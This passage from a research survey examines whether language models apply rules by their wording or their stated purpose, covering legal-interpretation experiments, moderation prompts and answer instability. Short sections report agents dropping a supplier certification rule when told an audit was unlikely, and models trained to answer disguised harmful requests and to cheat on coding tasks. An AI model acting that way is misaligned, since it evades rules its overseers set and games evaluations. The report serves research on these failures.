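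Every model remained sensitive to both text and purpose in every subset of the data that the researchers checked, though the size of the effects varied with the prompt and scale. Across the different prompts, scales and sets of stories, the estimated text effect ranged from 1.75 to 2.72 and the purpose effect from 0.8 to 1.19. For all four models, the text effect was smaller and the purpose effect larger on the newer stories, which by then had been online and could have been in their training data. Gemini 3 Flash produced usable ratings for only about 61% of the possible cases, so its figures come from a less complete sample than the others.

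Nunes and colleagues also report correlations between the models' average ratings and people's, with a median of about 0.91 and a minimum of 0.775. These correlations are less impressive than they seem, because half of the cases are controls in which text and purpose agree. A completely literal reader, who gave the top rating whenever the words were broken and the bottom rating otherwise, would correlate at 0.79 with the four averages from Flanagan's students given earlier. The purpose effects are better evidence that models aren't purely literal.

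### Telling a model to hurry, and letting it think for longer

People apply rules more literally when they have to wait before answering. Nunes and colleagues used this finding to test again whether models had memorised human results. They told models either "you will only have 4 seconds to answer" or "you must reflect 15 seconds before answering". The models had to reply with a single number, so neither instruction changed the amount of computation behind the reply. A model responding to its actual situation would therefore have no reason to change its verdict, while one that had memorised the human results might become more literal when told to reflect.

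Being told to hurry or to reflect had no detectable effect on two of the four older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Gemini Pro found a violation in 54% of over-inclusive cases when told to hurry and 70% when told to reflect, close to the human change from 52% to 67%. Claude 3 Opus went from 89% to 98%. On under-inclusive cases, people found fewer violations when told to reflect, but Gemini Pro hardly changed and Claude 3 Opus found slightly more (24% against 18%).

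These percentages also show how far models can differ from people when a rule's words and purpose conflict. After a delay, 67% of people found a violation in over-inclusive cases and 26% did in under-inclusive ones. The figures for Claude 3 Opus, when told to reflect, were 98% and 24%, so it was much stricter than people about the words but no more willing to extend a rule beyond them. The figures for Gemini Pro were 70% and about 49%. It treated over-inclusive cases roughly as people did, but was nearly twice as likely to find a violation when the rule's words allowed the behaviour. A correlation across all four kinds of case would largely hide these differences.

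When the researchers repeated the test with the four newer models, the instructions affected all of them. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same way as people, and Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the worry about memorisation. Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave more weight to purpose when told to reflect, the opposite of the human pattern. Unlike the effects of text and purpose, these changes often vanished under a different system prompt or answer scale. They seem too fragile to support a theory of how models read rules, but they show that an irrelevant remark about time can alter how literally a model applies a rule. Prompts that differ in any such detail therefore aren't comparable.

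The last experiment varied how much the models deliberated. Some recent models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can set the effort to low, medium or high. Nunes and colleagues ran five such models, all released by early July 2026, 60 times at each level. Effort made no detectable difference to GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. For GPT-oss 120B and Claude Sonnet 5, the abstract reports "a significant purpositivist trend" at higher effort, meaning a move towards purpose. People moved away from purpose when they had more time.

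That description goes a little further than the results support. A reader who moves towards purpose should find fewer violations in over-inclusive cases and more in under-inclusive ones. GPT-oss found fewer violations overall at medium and high effort than at low effort, which on its own looks more like leniency, although the change varied between kinds of case. The change also didn't grow steadily with effort, since the estimated gap from low effort was larger at medium (0.48) than at high (0.38). In Claude Sonnet 5, the text effect fell from 0.792 at low effort to 0.764 at medium and 0.691 at high, on a scale where 1 means the words alone decided the verdict. The words therefore mattered somewhat less, but the paper doesn't report that the purpose mattered more.

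Most of these models, then, seem to weigh text against purpose without much explicit reasoning. Nunes and colleagues compare this to the way fluent speakers apply a familiar concept. They also found, in a small sample of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, that it tended to be textualist even when only the rule's purpose had been violated, and that it seldom mentioned the purpose. The sample was too small and patchy to support firm conclusions (Claude Sonnet 5 produced reasoning in only 3 of its 24 high-effort responses). But purpose did affect the verdicts of all five models, so searching only the written reasoning for signs of it would have missed much of its influence.

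### Leaving the purpose out

All of these experiments state the rule's purpose, so they measure how much weight a model gives to a stated rationale, not whether it imports an unstated one. A model could easily do one without the other. One model might follow any reason it is given but read an unexplained rule literally, while another might give little weight to stated reasons but guess at a purpose when none is stated. The first model would look more purposive in the published figures, although only the second imports purposes.

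Using the same four cases in the silent condition would separate these two models. The researcher would have to remove the background story as well as the sentence about purpose, because a model could infer the purpose from the story instead of importing one. In Struchiner and colleagues' version, for example, the owner bans dogs after one has jumped, run about and barked. Flanagan and colleagues introduce a ban on shoes by describing a guest who dirtied the carpets.

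Suppose, with invented figures, that a model rates the four restaurant cases like this:

| Case | Purpose stated | Purpose left out |
|---|---|---|
| Unruly dog | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Guide dog | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Unruly monkey | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Colleagues at dinner | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With the purpose stated, the purpose effect is ((6.8 − 4.5) + (4.0 − 1.2)) ÷ 2 = 2.55. Without it, the effect is ((6.8 − 5.0) + (1.6 − 1.2)) ÷ 2 = 1.1, a bit under half as large. The gap between the unruly dog and the guide dog, which measures how far the model narrows the rule, shrinks only from 2.3 to 1.8. The gap between the monkey and the colleagues, which measures how far the model widens the rule, drops from 2.8 to 0.4. When no purpose is stated, this model may be guessing one and using it to exempt the guide dog, but it would rarely use such a guess to extend the rule to the monkey. A test that used only the guide dog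 could not detect that difference.

The remaining gap between the two dogs might have nothing to do with purpose. A model might well excuse Derek because he is blind, given how people treated the guide dog and the quiet dog. Replacing the guide dog with a quiet pet would remove most of that problem. Cases without a sympathetic or blameworthy person would be better still, but they may be hard to write for rules about how people behave.

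A researcher could find out which purpose a model had assumed by using Flanagan and colleagues' pairs of easy and obscure purposes as the two stated rationales in the four-condition comparison described earlier. The researcher could also use the likelihood ratings to predict in advance which rules will show the most importation. It should be strongest for rules with one obvious purpose and weaker for rules with several plausible ones.

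Giving people the same materials would show whether they read the rules as models do. If people also clear the quiet dog more often than the unruly one when nobody has explained the ban, a model that does so is reading the rule much as its author could have expected. A model that narrows or widens rules far more than people do would be harder to defend, even for someone who sides with Fuller.

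## Experiments that change the stated rationale

In the previous section's experiments, researchers told models what a rule was for and varied what the person in the story did. In a rationale edit, the researcher keeps the rule and the case fixed, changes only the stated rationale, and checks whether the model's verdict changes.

The four-condition comparison described earlier included one such edit, which changed the rationale from noise to allergies in the case of the quiet dog. The model judges each version many times, and the researcher subtracts the rate of "rule broken" judgments under the original rationale from the rate under the new one. In the invented example, the rate rises from 0.25 to 0.97, a difference of 72 percentage points. The researcher then repeats the comparison for other cases and other rules.

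Changing a rule's stated purpose while keeping the case the same helps show whether the purpose affects a model's verdict. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a ban on shoes that exists to keep a floor clean, and a visitor who walks in barefoot with very dirty feet. A model may rule against this visitor because of the rule's purpose, or just because of a general bias against dirty feet. If the researcher keeps the feet dirty but changes the purpose from cleanliness to quiet, that bias can't easily explain a change in the verdict.

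An edit on its own still measures only the weight of a stated reason, so detecting purpose importation requires the silent condition as well.

### What makes an edit clean

Ideally, the two rationales differ only in the purpose they give. They should be about equally long, appear in the same place in the prompt and sound equally firm. For example, "the owner would rather avoid noise" and "the owner must protect her guests' health" differ in urgency as well as purpose. Neither rationale should add facts about the case or mention it by name, because the model can infer from a mention of small dogs that the rule covers them.

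Even with careful wording, some differences between the conditions remain. Allergies are more serious than noise, so a model might be stricter with the allergy rationale for that reason alone. To check for this, the experiment can add a second case that reverses which purpose favors applying the rule more strongly, such as a dog barking on an open terrace, where the noise carries further than the hair. The silent condition is also shorter than the others, so adding an irrelevant sentence to it, such as "The owner put up this sign in March", would show whether any extra text changes the verdict.

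The tone of a stated rationale matters because models can react strongly to remarks that don't change a rule's content or purpose. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000, and those suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated only the requirement, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt also included a remark that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini did so in 34% of trials. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48%, while GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. These figures measure the models' own choices, not their judgments of someone else, but they suggest that a rationale that makes a rule sound optional could change verdicts because of its tone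 rather than the purpose it states.

An edit can also fail because the reader hardly uses the rule. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment on human developers who had to write explanations for the users of an AI system. Their policy either stated no purpose or gave its purpose as human dignity or human–AI collaboration, and it came in a short and a comprehensive version. The researchers found no difference between the purposes. But the developers also rarely named an organisation to contact in case of harm, which the policy required in its first sentence. A purpose can't have much influence on people who skip the requirements, so the result is weak evidence of how careful readers would respond. An experiment on models needs at least one easy case where the rationale ought to matter, to check that they use it.

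### Tobia's survey and the search for a prompt

Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, ran an early experiment that changed the rationale stated to a language model. They mainly wanted to know whether a model could provide evidence of what ordinary people mean by a word in a statute. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over GPT-4, the better model, because they wanted answers to vary as they would in a human sample and worried that GPT-4 would nearly always give the majority view. They set the temperature to 1 and collected 100 answers about each object under each prompt.

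Their benchmark was a survey that the legal scholar Kevin Tobia published in 2020. He asked people online whether each of 25 objects was a vehicle. About 97% said yes for a truck, 67% for a bicycle, 51% for a wheelchair, 19% for a drone and 5% for crutches. (Engel and McAdams describe these as the answers of 2,835 people, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/73, so the answers for each object probably come from 73 of them.)

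GPT-3.5 did badly on the same yes-or-no question. It always called eleven of the objects vehicles, never called three of them vehicles, and included wheelchairs, toy cars and drones much too often. Asking it to define "vehicle" first made its answers even more extreme. When it was asked to estimate what percentage of the survey's participants had said yes, its average estimates clustered around the middle of the range. All three sets of answers differed significantly from the human ones.

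The fourth prompt also asked about the participants, but offered seven verbal answers from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". The researchers could no longer detect a significant difference from the human results (p = .28) and used this prompt as their starting point. However, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used compares the overall distributions of two sets of figures without matching them by object, so estimates for individual objects could still differ widely. GPT-3.5's average estimate for a drone was about 76%, against 19% in the survey.

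### Quoting the rule without a purpose

Engel and McAdams next told the model why they were asking, without giving the rule's purpose: "There is a rule that says: no vehicles in the park." The model became more cautious about calling things vehicles, and the difference from the neutral prompt was close to significant (p = .0754). Because it gave high figures for mopeds and strollers and low ones for drones and wheelchairs, they wondered whether it had read the rule as protecting visitors from harm. If so, this would be purpose importation before anyone had mentioned a purpose.

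The details support this only in part. Drones can hurt people, so a model that read a protective purpose into the rule had little reason to let them in, but strollers pose little danger. Engel and McAdams also repeated the step with four other rules, which helps to separate the effect of the park rule from the effect of mentioning any rule. One made it a crime to drive a vehicle under the influence of alcohol or drugs, another made owners liable for accidents even without negligence, a third increased the punishment for violent crimes involving a vehicle, and the fourth required owners to list their vehicles in a census.

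The drone's figure fell from 76% to 55% under the park rule, but it was between 48% and 59% under the other four. A wish to protect people in a park can't explain why a census question had the same effect. The figure for strollers was 71% under the park rule and 72% under the one about violent crime, so it isn't specific to parks either.

Mopeds and wheelchairs fit the suggestion better. Mopeds got 72% under the park rule, higher than under any of the other rules (60–66%), and wheelchairs got 57%, lower than under any of the other rules (59–71%). A model that assumed a protective purpose would produce this pattern. So might a model trained on many real park notices, which often ban mopeds and admit wheelchairs, or one that tended to avoid excluding disabled visitors. The pattern involves only two of the 25 objects, and some gaps are as small as two points, so it is at best weak evidence of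 importation.

Stating the protective purpose would have been a better test. If the model had assumed that purpose all along, stating it should have changed the answers much less than a different purpose did. The next step of the study did state purposes, but it used a new prompt, so the results can't be compared in this way. Crutches got 14% when the researchers quoted the bare rule and between 39% and 52% under the various purposes, but it's impossible to tell how much of that increase came from the purposes and how much from the prompt.

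### Six purposes for one rule

Engel and McAdams gave the model six different reasons for the park rule:

- Visitors had complained about noise and air pollution.
- Inattentive pedestrians had collided with cars or bicycles.
- Some vehicles took up too much space.
- Vehicles had damaged the grass, gardens and small structures.
- People from far away, who paid no local taxes, were driving in and crowding the park.
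- Vehicles made the park less beautiful.

They first added these reasons to the prompt that had matched Tobia's survey, but the model classed far too many objects as vehicles. They then described to the model an imaginary experiment in which participants had read the rule and its official justification. The model had to name the five objects participants were most likely to have listed as the rule's intended targets. It then estimated, on the same seven-point scale, how many participants had judged that the rule covered the object in question.

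The results for five of the 25 objects were:

| Object | Noise and pollution | Accidents | Space | Damage | Outsiders | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 74% | 66% | 73% | 71% | 71% | 74% |
| Bicycle | 80% | 82% | 81% | 81% | 74% | 80% |
| Drone | 53% | 58% | 57% | 57% | 61% | 56% |
| Pogo stick | 36% | 50% | 46% | 46% | 40% | 46% |
| Crutches | 43% | 46% | 39% | 52% | 48% | 42% |

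The purposes made little difference overall. Averaged over all 25 objects, the figures range only from about 62% for noise and pollution to about 65% for space. Even for the bicycle, the model's estimates were 80% under the noise and pollution rationale and 82% under the accident rationale. A larger gap would be expected, because the noise and pollution rationale gives the least reason to keep out a bicycle, which is quiet and produces no fumes, while the accident rationale names bicycles as part of the problem. That wording is a flaw in the edit, since it practically states that bicycles count, and it should have exaggerated the effect of purpose.

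Engel and McAdams concluded that GPT-3.5 was unlikely to extend a rule to things with similar harmful effects, or to exempt obvious vehicles that the stated concern hardly applied to. They added that ordinary people would probably read the rule in the same way. That doesn't follow, because the percentages in their study describe how likely GPT is to give a positive answer, not how people use words, as a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out. In experiments by Flanagan and colleagues, purpose did affect people's verdicts.

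The prompt may also be unreliable. Engel and McAdams's first lesson from their own work is to distrust any prompt that hasn't been tested against a human benchmark. Tobia's survey could not serve as that benchmark here, because its respondents weren't told a purpose. Under all six purposes, the model also predicted that more people would call a bicycle a vehicle than would call a truck one, although in the survey 97% of people called a truck a vehicle and only 67% called a bicycle one. A prompt that produces this error may not be sensitive enough to measure the smaller effects of purpose.

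### When the number of answers has no limit

Engel and McAdams tested whether the purposes produced different figures for the same object, and no difference between two purposes was significant at the 5% level. The lowest p-value was .063, for the pogo stick (36% under noise and pollution, 50% under accidents). But in a regression that combined all the objects, every purpose except the one about outsiders differed from noise and pollution.

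They then argued that significance is the wrong criterion for results like these. A significance test checks whether a difference could be an accident of who happened to be in the sample. This makes sense for a survey, because the researcher can't easily question thousands more people. But a researcher can always ask a model again, and with enough answers, any difference that is not exactly zero becomes significant. Automobiles got 78% under the accident purpose and 82% under the space purpose. If these percentages stayed the same with 1,000 answers per purpose, the difference would be significant (p = .029). With 20,000 per purpose, even a difference of one point would be significant (p = .011).

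For Engel and McAdams, whether the difference is large enough to matter depends on the law. If courts require an unusually clear statement before they allow some government action, it makes no difference whether 55% or 60% of people would read the statute as allowing it. Without such a presumption, a few percentage points could decide the case.

Engel and McAdams are right that a low p-value can't make a tiny difference important. But their calculation assumes that the percentages from the first 100 answers would hardly change with more answers, and a gap of four points could easily shrink or reverse. They also read a lot into small gaps. The model gave lower figures for trucks under the accident purpose than under the others, which is odd if it was following that purpose. They suggest that the model treated trucks as safe enough, but chance is a simpler explanation.

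Even fifty thousand answers would establish only that the model responds differently to two particular sentences, and the cause might be their wording. The sentence about beauty gives its reason in eight words, while the one about outsiders takes 24. To test whether the purposes themselves matter, a researcher would have to phrase each purpose in several ways and check that the difference persists across the versions, and preferably across rules.

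The test Engel and McAdams used was probably also too insensitive. It treated each figure as a number of "yes" answers out of 100, but the model had answered on a seven-point scale, and the figures appear to be average ratings. One figure from an earlier step is 75.67%, which can't be a count out of 100. Average ratings usually vary less than yes-or-no answers, so the test would have overestimated the role of chance. The results suggest that it did. With six purposes and 25 objects, there are 375 possible comparisons, and about 37 should fall below the 10% level by chance alone. Engel and McAdams report four. The lack of significant differences is therefore poor evidence that purpose had no effect, although the effects were clearly small.

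### Why later experiments found larger effects

Nunes and colleagues, by contrast, found that purpose had a considerable effect on every model in their first experiment. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this apparent contradiction.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the models they used. Engel and McAdams used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already the weaker of OpenAI's two models at the time, and Nunes and colleagues used newer ones. A weak model might rely on the typical meaning of "vehicle" and fail to work out what a purpose implies for a drone or a bicycle. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies don't test it, because they share no model and no prompt.

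The two studies also asked different questions. Nunes and colleagues described someone's behaviour and asked whether that person had broken the rule. Engel and McAdams first asked whether an object was a vehicle, and even when they asked, in their final prompt, whether the object came under the rule, they described no behaviour. Wheeling a bicycle slowly along a path doesn't harm the grass, but riding one across a flower bed does damage. A model given only the word "bicycle" can't distinguish these cases, so it has less chance to apply the rule's purpose.

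Asking for a prediction may have weakened the effect further. A model could judge that a quiet bicycle shouldn't count under a noise rule and still predict that most people would count it. If a model's predictions are uncertain, its answers may also vary widely whichever purpose it is given, and wide variation hides small differences. When Engel and McAdams asked for predictions as percentages, GPT-3.5's answers ranged from 0 to 100, and only their averages lay near the middle.

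The purposes and objects also didn't conflict very often. A truck is noisy, dangerous, bulky, hard on lawns and ugly, so nearly all the purposes support the obvious answer. By contrast, Nunes and colleagues built half of their cases so that the rule's words and purpose pointed in opposite directions. Having few conflicts would reduce the average effect, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the bicycle's figure changed so little.

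Part of the contradiction may come from comparing two different measurements. The purpose effect in Nunes and colleagues compares a guide dog with an unruly dog, so it includes any difference in how the model treats blind customers and bad pet owners. A rationale edit keeps the animal and the owner the same. Struchiner and colleagues found that people were far more lenient towards a guide dog than towards a quiet dog that was no more of a nuisance, which suggests that keeping them the same matters.

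The type of question and the lack of conflict between words and purpose seem the most likely causes, because both would weaken the effect in any model. Checking this would take little time or money, since Engel and McAdams spent about fifty dollars and a couple of days on their entire study. A researcher could give one current model the park rule, describe an electric moped ridden silently across the grass, and state either the noise purpose or the damage purpose. Half the prompts would ask whether the rider broke the rule, and the other half would ask how many people would say that a moped is a vehicle. If the purpose changed the first answer and not the second, the type of question would be the main cause. If it changed neither, the results of Nunes and colleagues might be due more to their cases than to purpose.

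### Reasons in platform policies

Developers and researchers increasingly recommend giving models reasons along with rules. *Think Before You Act* (2026) advises this for AI agents, on the grounds that people comply more consistently with rules they understand. Whether the same is true of models has to be tested.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on a real policy with and without its reasons. The models judged 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers had labelled the posts by hand, and a third had settled disagreements. Every prompt contained short descriptions of the categories of harmful content. Some prompts added the policy's rationale, some added detailed rules and exceptions, and some added both.

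Models flagged the most posts when they had only the descriptions, far more than the human labellers did. Adding the rationale reduced flagging and brought the models, especially the Qwen models, closer to human judgment. The detailed rules had a larger effect, roughly halving the flagging rates. But when the prompt already contained the detailed rules, adding the rationale increased flagging slightly.

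The prompt with only the descriptions resembles a silent condition, and models might have flagged heavily because they assumed a broader protective purpose than Bluesky's. But general caution would have the same effect. The rationale also did more than give a reason. It ran to 1,574 words, more than six times the length of the descriptions, and included guidelines on protected expression. Those guidelines work partly as a list of exceptions, so models may have flagged less because the policy now allowed more. A cleaner experiment would compare two rationales of equal length, one that put users' safety first and one that put free expression first, with no guidance about particular kinds of post.

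Majumdar and colleagues also report that 95–96% of a model's decisions stayed the same whichever parts of the policy it saw. This isn't strong evidence that reasons hardly matter, because a model doesn't need a rationale to approve an ordinary post. A thousand of the posts came from verified organisations and contained nothing harmful, and only 2.7% of another thousand, drawn at random, were unsafe. It would be more informative to measure how often decisions changed on posts where the category's description and the policy's rationale conflicted.

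### Reasons in training

A developer can also change the reasons that a model learns in training. In January 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways, and that it was revising the constitution for its Claude models to explain this. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that, in the company's own experiments, the reasons in its alignment training data mattered more than the actions. Those experiments tested what a model learns from examples of good behaviour, so they don't show how it reads a particular rule.

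Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to a rationale edit. They trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. For example, it said that the model doesn't help people cause serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

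The models learned these reasons. When the researchers asked them to explain a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the model with the American rationale cited American outcomes. The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding them for breaking the rules, for instance by answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The reasons made little difference to how well the models kept to the rules, and after this training the three versions gave harmful answers at overlapping rates. The two versions that had reasons also learned to cheat on coding tasks when the researchers rewarded cheating.

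This experiment tested whether a reason makes a rule harder to train away. Under both the patriotic rationale and the bare rules, a model should refuse a harmful request, so a model that cared deeply about the rationale could behave identically to one that ignored it. Testing interpretation would require cases where the rationale and the rules conflict, such as a request that would seriously harm someone but strengthen America's position in AI. If the model with the patriotic rationale helped more often than the one with bare rules, the rationale would have narrowed the rule against harm.

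Khursheed and colleagues also describe an experiment by Li and others that did look at how models interpret their own rules. It compared rules alone with the same rules plus an explanation of the values behind them. Models that had learned the explanations were less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it. The two findings are compatible, because Li and others tested the models without first rewarding them for breaking the rules. An explanation might make models less likely to reinterpret a rule in ordinary use, yet do little to stop them from breaking it once training rewards them for doing so.

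## Repeated questions, rewordings and surrounding rules

Every comparison described so far depends on how often a model gives a particular verdict, and that rate can change for reasons unrelated to any purpose the model reads into the rule. The verdict may change when the model answers an identical prompt again, when someone rewords the prompt without altering its meaning, or when the rule appears alongside other rules. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. Running a prompt more often averages out chance differences between runs, but it can't correct for an odd wording. Testing "no dogs" alone, even with many runs and wordings, won't show how a model reads it on a sign that also says "no smoking" and "please be considerate of other guests".

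### Splitting the variance

Suppose a researcher asks about the quiet dog in ten wordings that mean the same thing, and runs each one many times. If the model finds that the customer broke the rule in 90% of runs with five of the wordings and 30% with the other five, the overall rate is 60%.

A verdict that comes out as "broken" with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). This is zero if the model always gives the same verdict, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model is evenly split. Here the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it has two parts:

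- Within wordings, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for five of them and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the rest, which averages 0.15.
- Between wordings, each rate is 0.3 away from the overall rate, which gives a variance of 0.3² = 0.09.

So chance accounts for a bit more than 60% of the variance and wording for the rest. A thousand runs of a single wording would give a precise estimate of either 0.9 or 0.3, but neither shows how the model answers the question in general. Too few runs of each wording make wording look more important than it is. If all ten wordings had the same true rate of 0.6, ten runs of each would still produce rates with a variance of about 0.02, which the researcher has to subtract from the observed variance between wordings.

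Now suppose the researcher also tests each wording with the rule inside a long list of house rules, and the rates fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and from 0.3 to 0.1. Across both settings, the overall rate is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.15 comes from chance, 0.09 from wording and 0.01 from the surrounding rules. The surrounding rules account for little of the variance, but they lower the rate by 20 percentage points with every wording, so one customer in five gets a different verdict. Researchers should therefore report the size and direction of a shift as well as its share of the variance.

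### Asking the same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured chance variation alone. They took 500 US federal appeals cases in which one judge dissented, so both sides had a serious argument. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts of each case and each side's best arguments, and changed the names in case the tested models had seen the original decision in training. The researchers then asked three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each question 20 times at temperature zero.

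At a temperature of 0, a model should always pick its likeliest next word, so the same prompt should get the same answer. Yet Claude changed sides at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini on 50.4%. The researchers couldn't inspect these systems, but they suggest that the companies' servers may do the same sums in different orders, causing tiny rounding differences. Because the models were asked to think step by step, a small difference early on could plausibly have led to a different argument. The researchers also tested o1, which always runs at a temperature of 1, on 50 of the questions, and it changed sides on 14.

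These percentages count a question that split 19 to 1 the same as one that split 10 to 10, and for GPT-4o and Gemini a disproportionate number of the split questions were close to 19 to 1. The count also depends on the number of runs. If a model has a 1% chance of giving the less common answer, that answer will appear in a set of 20 runs only about 18% of the time, but in a set of 200 runs about 87% of the time. Variance is a fairer basis for comparing models. The questions were also hard by design, and the same models might be much steadier on easier ones.

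A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had only weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. In a case about commercial speech, the legal test was whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary". All three models found that the restriction passed this test in the runs where they upheld it and failed it in the runs where they didn't. The prompt had supplied the arguments for both sides, so a model could contradict itself without bringing in anything from outside the prompt.

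The instability also did not come mainly from the questions. Only 24 questions drew conflicting answers from each of the three models, about twice as many as chance would predict. If ambiguous rules were the main cause, the models should have wavered on the same questions much more often.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that judge models also gave the same piece of writing different scores in different runs, and that the scores were "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

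### Rewording the question

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested how wording affects models' answers, according to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026). He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers changed. He found considerable sensitivity to wording across various models and training methods. However, the paraphrases covered the whole scenario, including the term in dispute, so some may have changed the substance. Replacing "landscaping" with "garden improvements", for example, may change the correct answer.

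Purushothama and colleagues kept the scenario fixed and varied only the question. They tested 14 open models and GPT-4 on 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies. One version of the question asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". The other eight reversed the order of the answers, added a "not", asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or offered options A and B. Models gave the same verdict on all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

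That result overstates the problem, because several of the models were very small or had no training in following instructions, and some of the questions were confusing. Even people struggle to say whether they disagree with the statement that John is not covered. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But confusing questions can't be the whole explanation, because the verdicts were unanimous for only 33% of items even without the four versions that most often produced a deviant answer.

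Three of the 15 models had the opposite fault and gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question in all 138 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. Such a model would have zero variance on that wording, so it would look perfectly reliable to anyone who tested it on a single case.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using an earlier survey that had collected about 30 answers per scenario. GPT-4 matched people best, but only when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Its probabilities then accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered. With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it agreed with the majority in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%.

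One of GPT-4's disagreements with people looks a little like purpose importation. Belinda, a sculptor, has insurance against damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people did. It may have inferred that the policy was meant to protect homes from indoor leaks, and widened "water" to include paint. But the question was how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub clearly is one. GPT-4 may have answered that narrower question without accounting for the word "water". Asking about the word "water" would help distinguish these explanations, while repeating the original question would not.

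### Newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other models in that experiment from 2024 or earlier, and later models seem more consistent. Purushothama and colleagues summarise a follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026), who tested GPT-5 on similar materials with fewer rewordings and new human answers. In reasoning mode, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but its verdicts still didn't correlate well with people's. *Speaking of Language* likewise describes the leading commercial models as less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, though they can still give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no. This fits the results of Nunes and colleagues, in which newer models remained sensitive to both text and purpose when the prompt and the answer scale changed.

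Part of the earlier instability may have come from how researchers scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that modern models are more robust to rewording than people had thought. They tested seven models on six benchmarks and found that performance varied much less between wordings when a judge model graded the answers. On these benchmarks, a lenient grader can recognise a right answer in unexpected words, but this helps less with a verdict on a rule, where the "yes" or "no" is itself the result. Purushothama and colleagues had used the probability of the first word of each reply, which they found more robust than reading the replies by hand.

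There is less evidence about judge models. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes the stability of judge models' verdicts under equivalent wordings as "largely unexamined" and offers a benchmark for measuring it.

GPT-5's verdicts were fairly steady but still differed from people's, so chance and wording are unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-5 may have read purposes into the policies that ordinary readers don't see, or it may have applied the definitions more literally than they do, and a robustness test can't distinguish between these explanations.

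### Judges who consult models

Some judges have started to ask models what legal words mean. In 2024 a US federal appeals court had to decide whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, consulted ChatGPT in a separate opinion. According to *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025), his reasons were that models learn from ordinary language in many kinds of source, that anyone can use them, and that they are "probably less vulnerable to manipulation than dictionaries", provided the judge documents the process. He proposed them as one tool among several. In a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", he gave Claude the same prompt twice and got slightly different answers, according to United Policyholders' *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*.

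Arbel and Hoffman (2023) give the main academic defence in *Generative Interpretation*, arguing that models are good enough for many contract disputes in which current methods cost more. Judges often rely on their own sense of what words mean, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their reading. Surveys would correct this, but few courts could commission one for every disputed clause.

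Purushothama and colleagues describe work by Eric Martínez that gives this defence some support. Using questions from decided US cases, he found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of them, and concluded that models can track the public's reading at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. If courts do no better, the error rate by itself is a weak objection. Sensitivity to wording is a stronger objection, because a lawyer can keep rewording a question until a model gives the answer the client wants, and can't do that to a judge. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) showed that extremely subtle changes to a prompt, which a judge might make by accident, can produce opposite answers.

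Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply to the defenders that the method has two gaps. One is a reliability gap, since small changes to the prompt or the system can reverse the answer. The other is an epistemic gap, since nobody has established that the answers measure what they are supposed to. They compare this to surveying breakfast-cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun. A huge, well-run survey would give a very stable figure, but it would measure only what people believe. They add that closing one gap can widen the other. For example, Arbel and Hoffman take precise readings from inside a model, which makes the method more repeatable, but then they have to explain why those readings should count as evidence of meaning.

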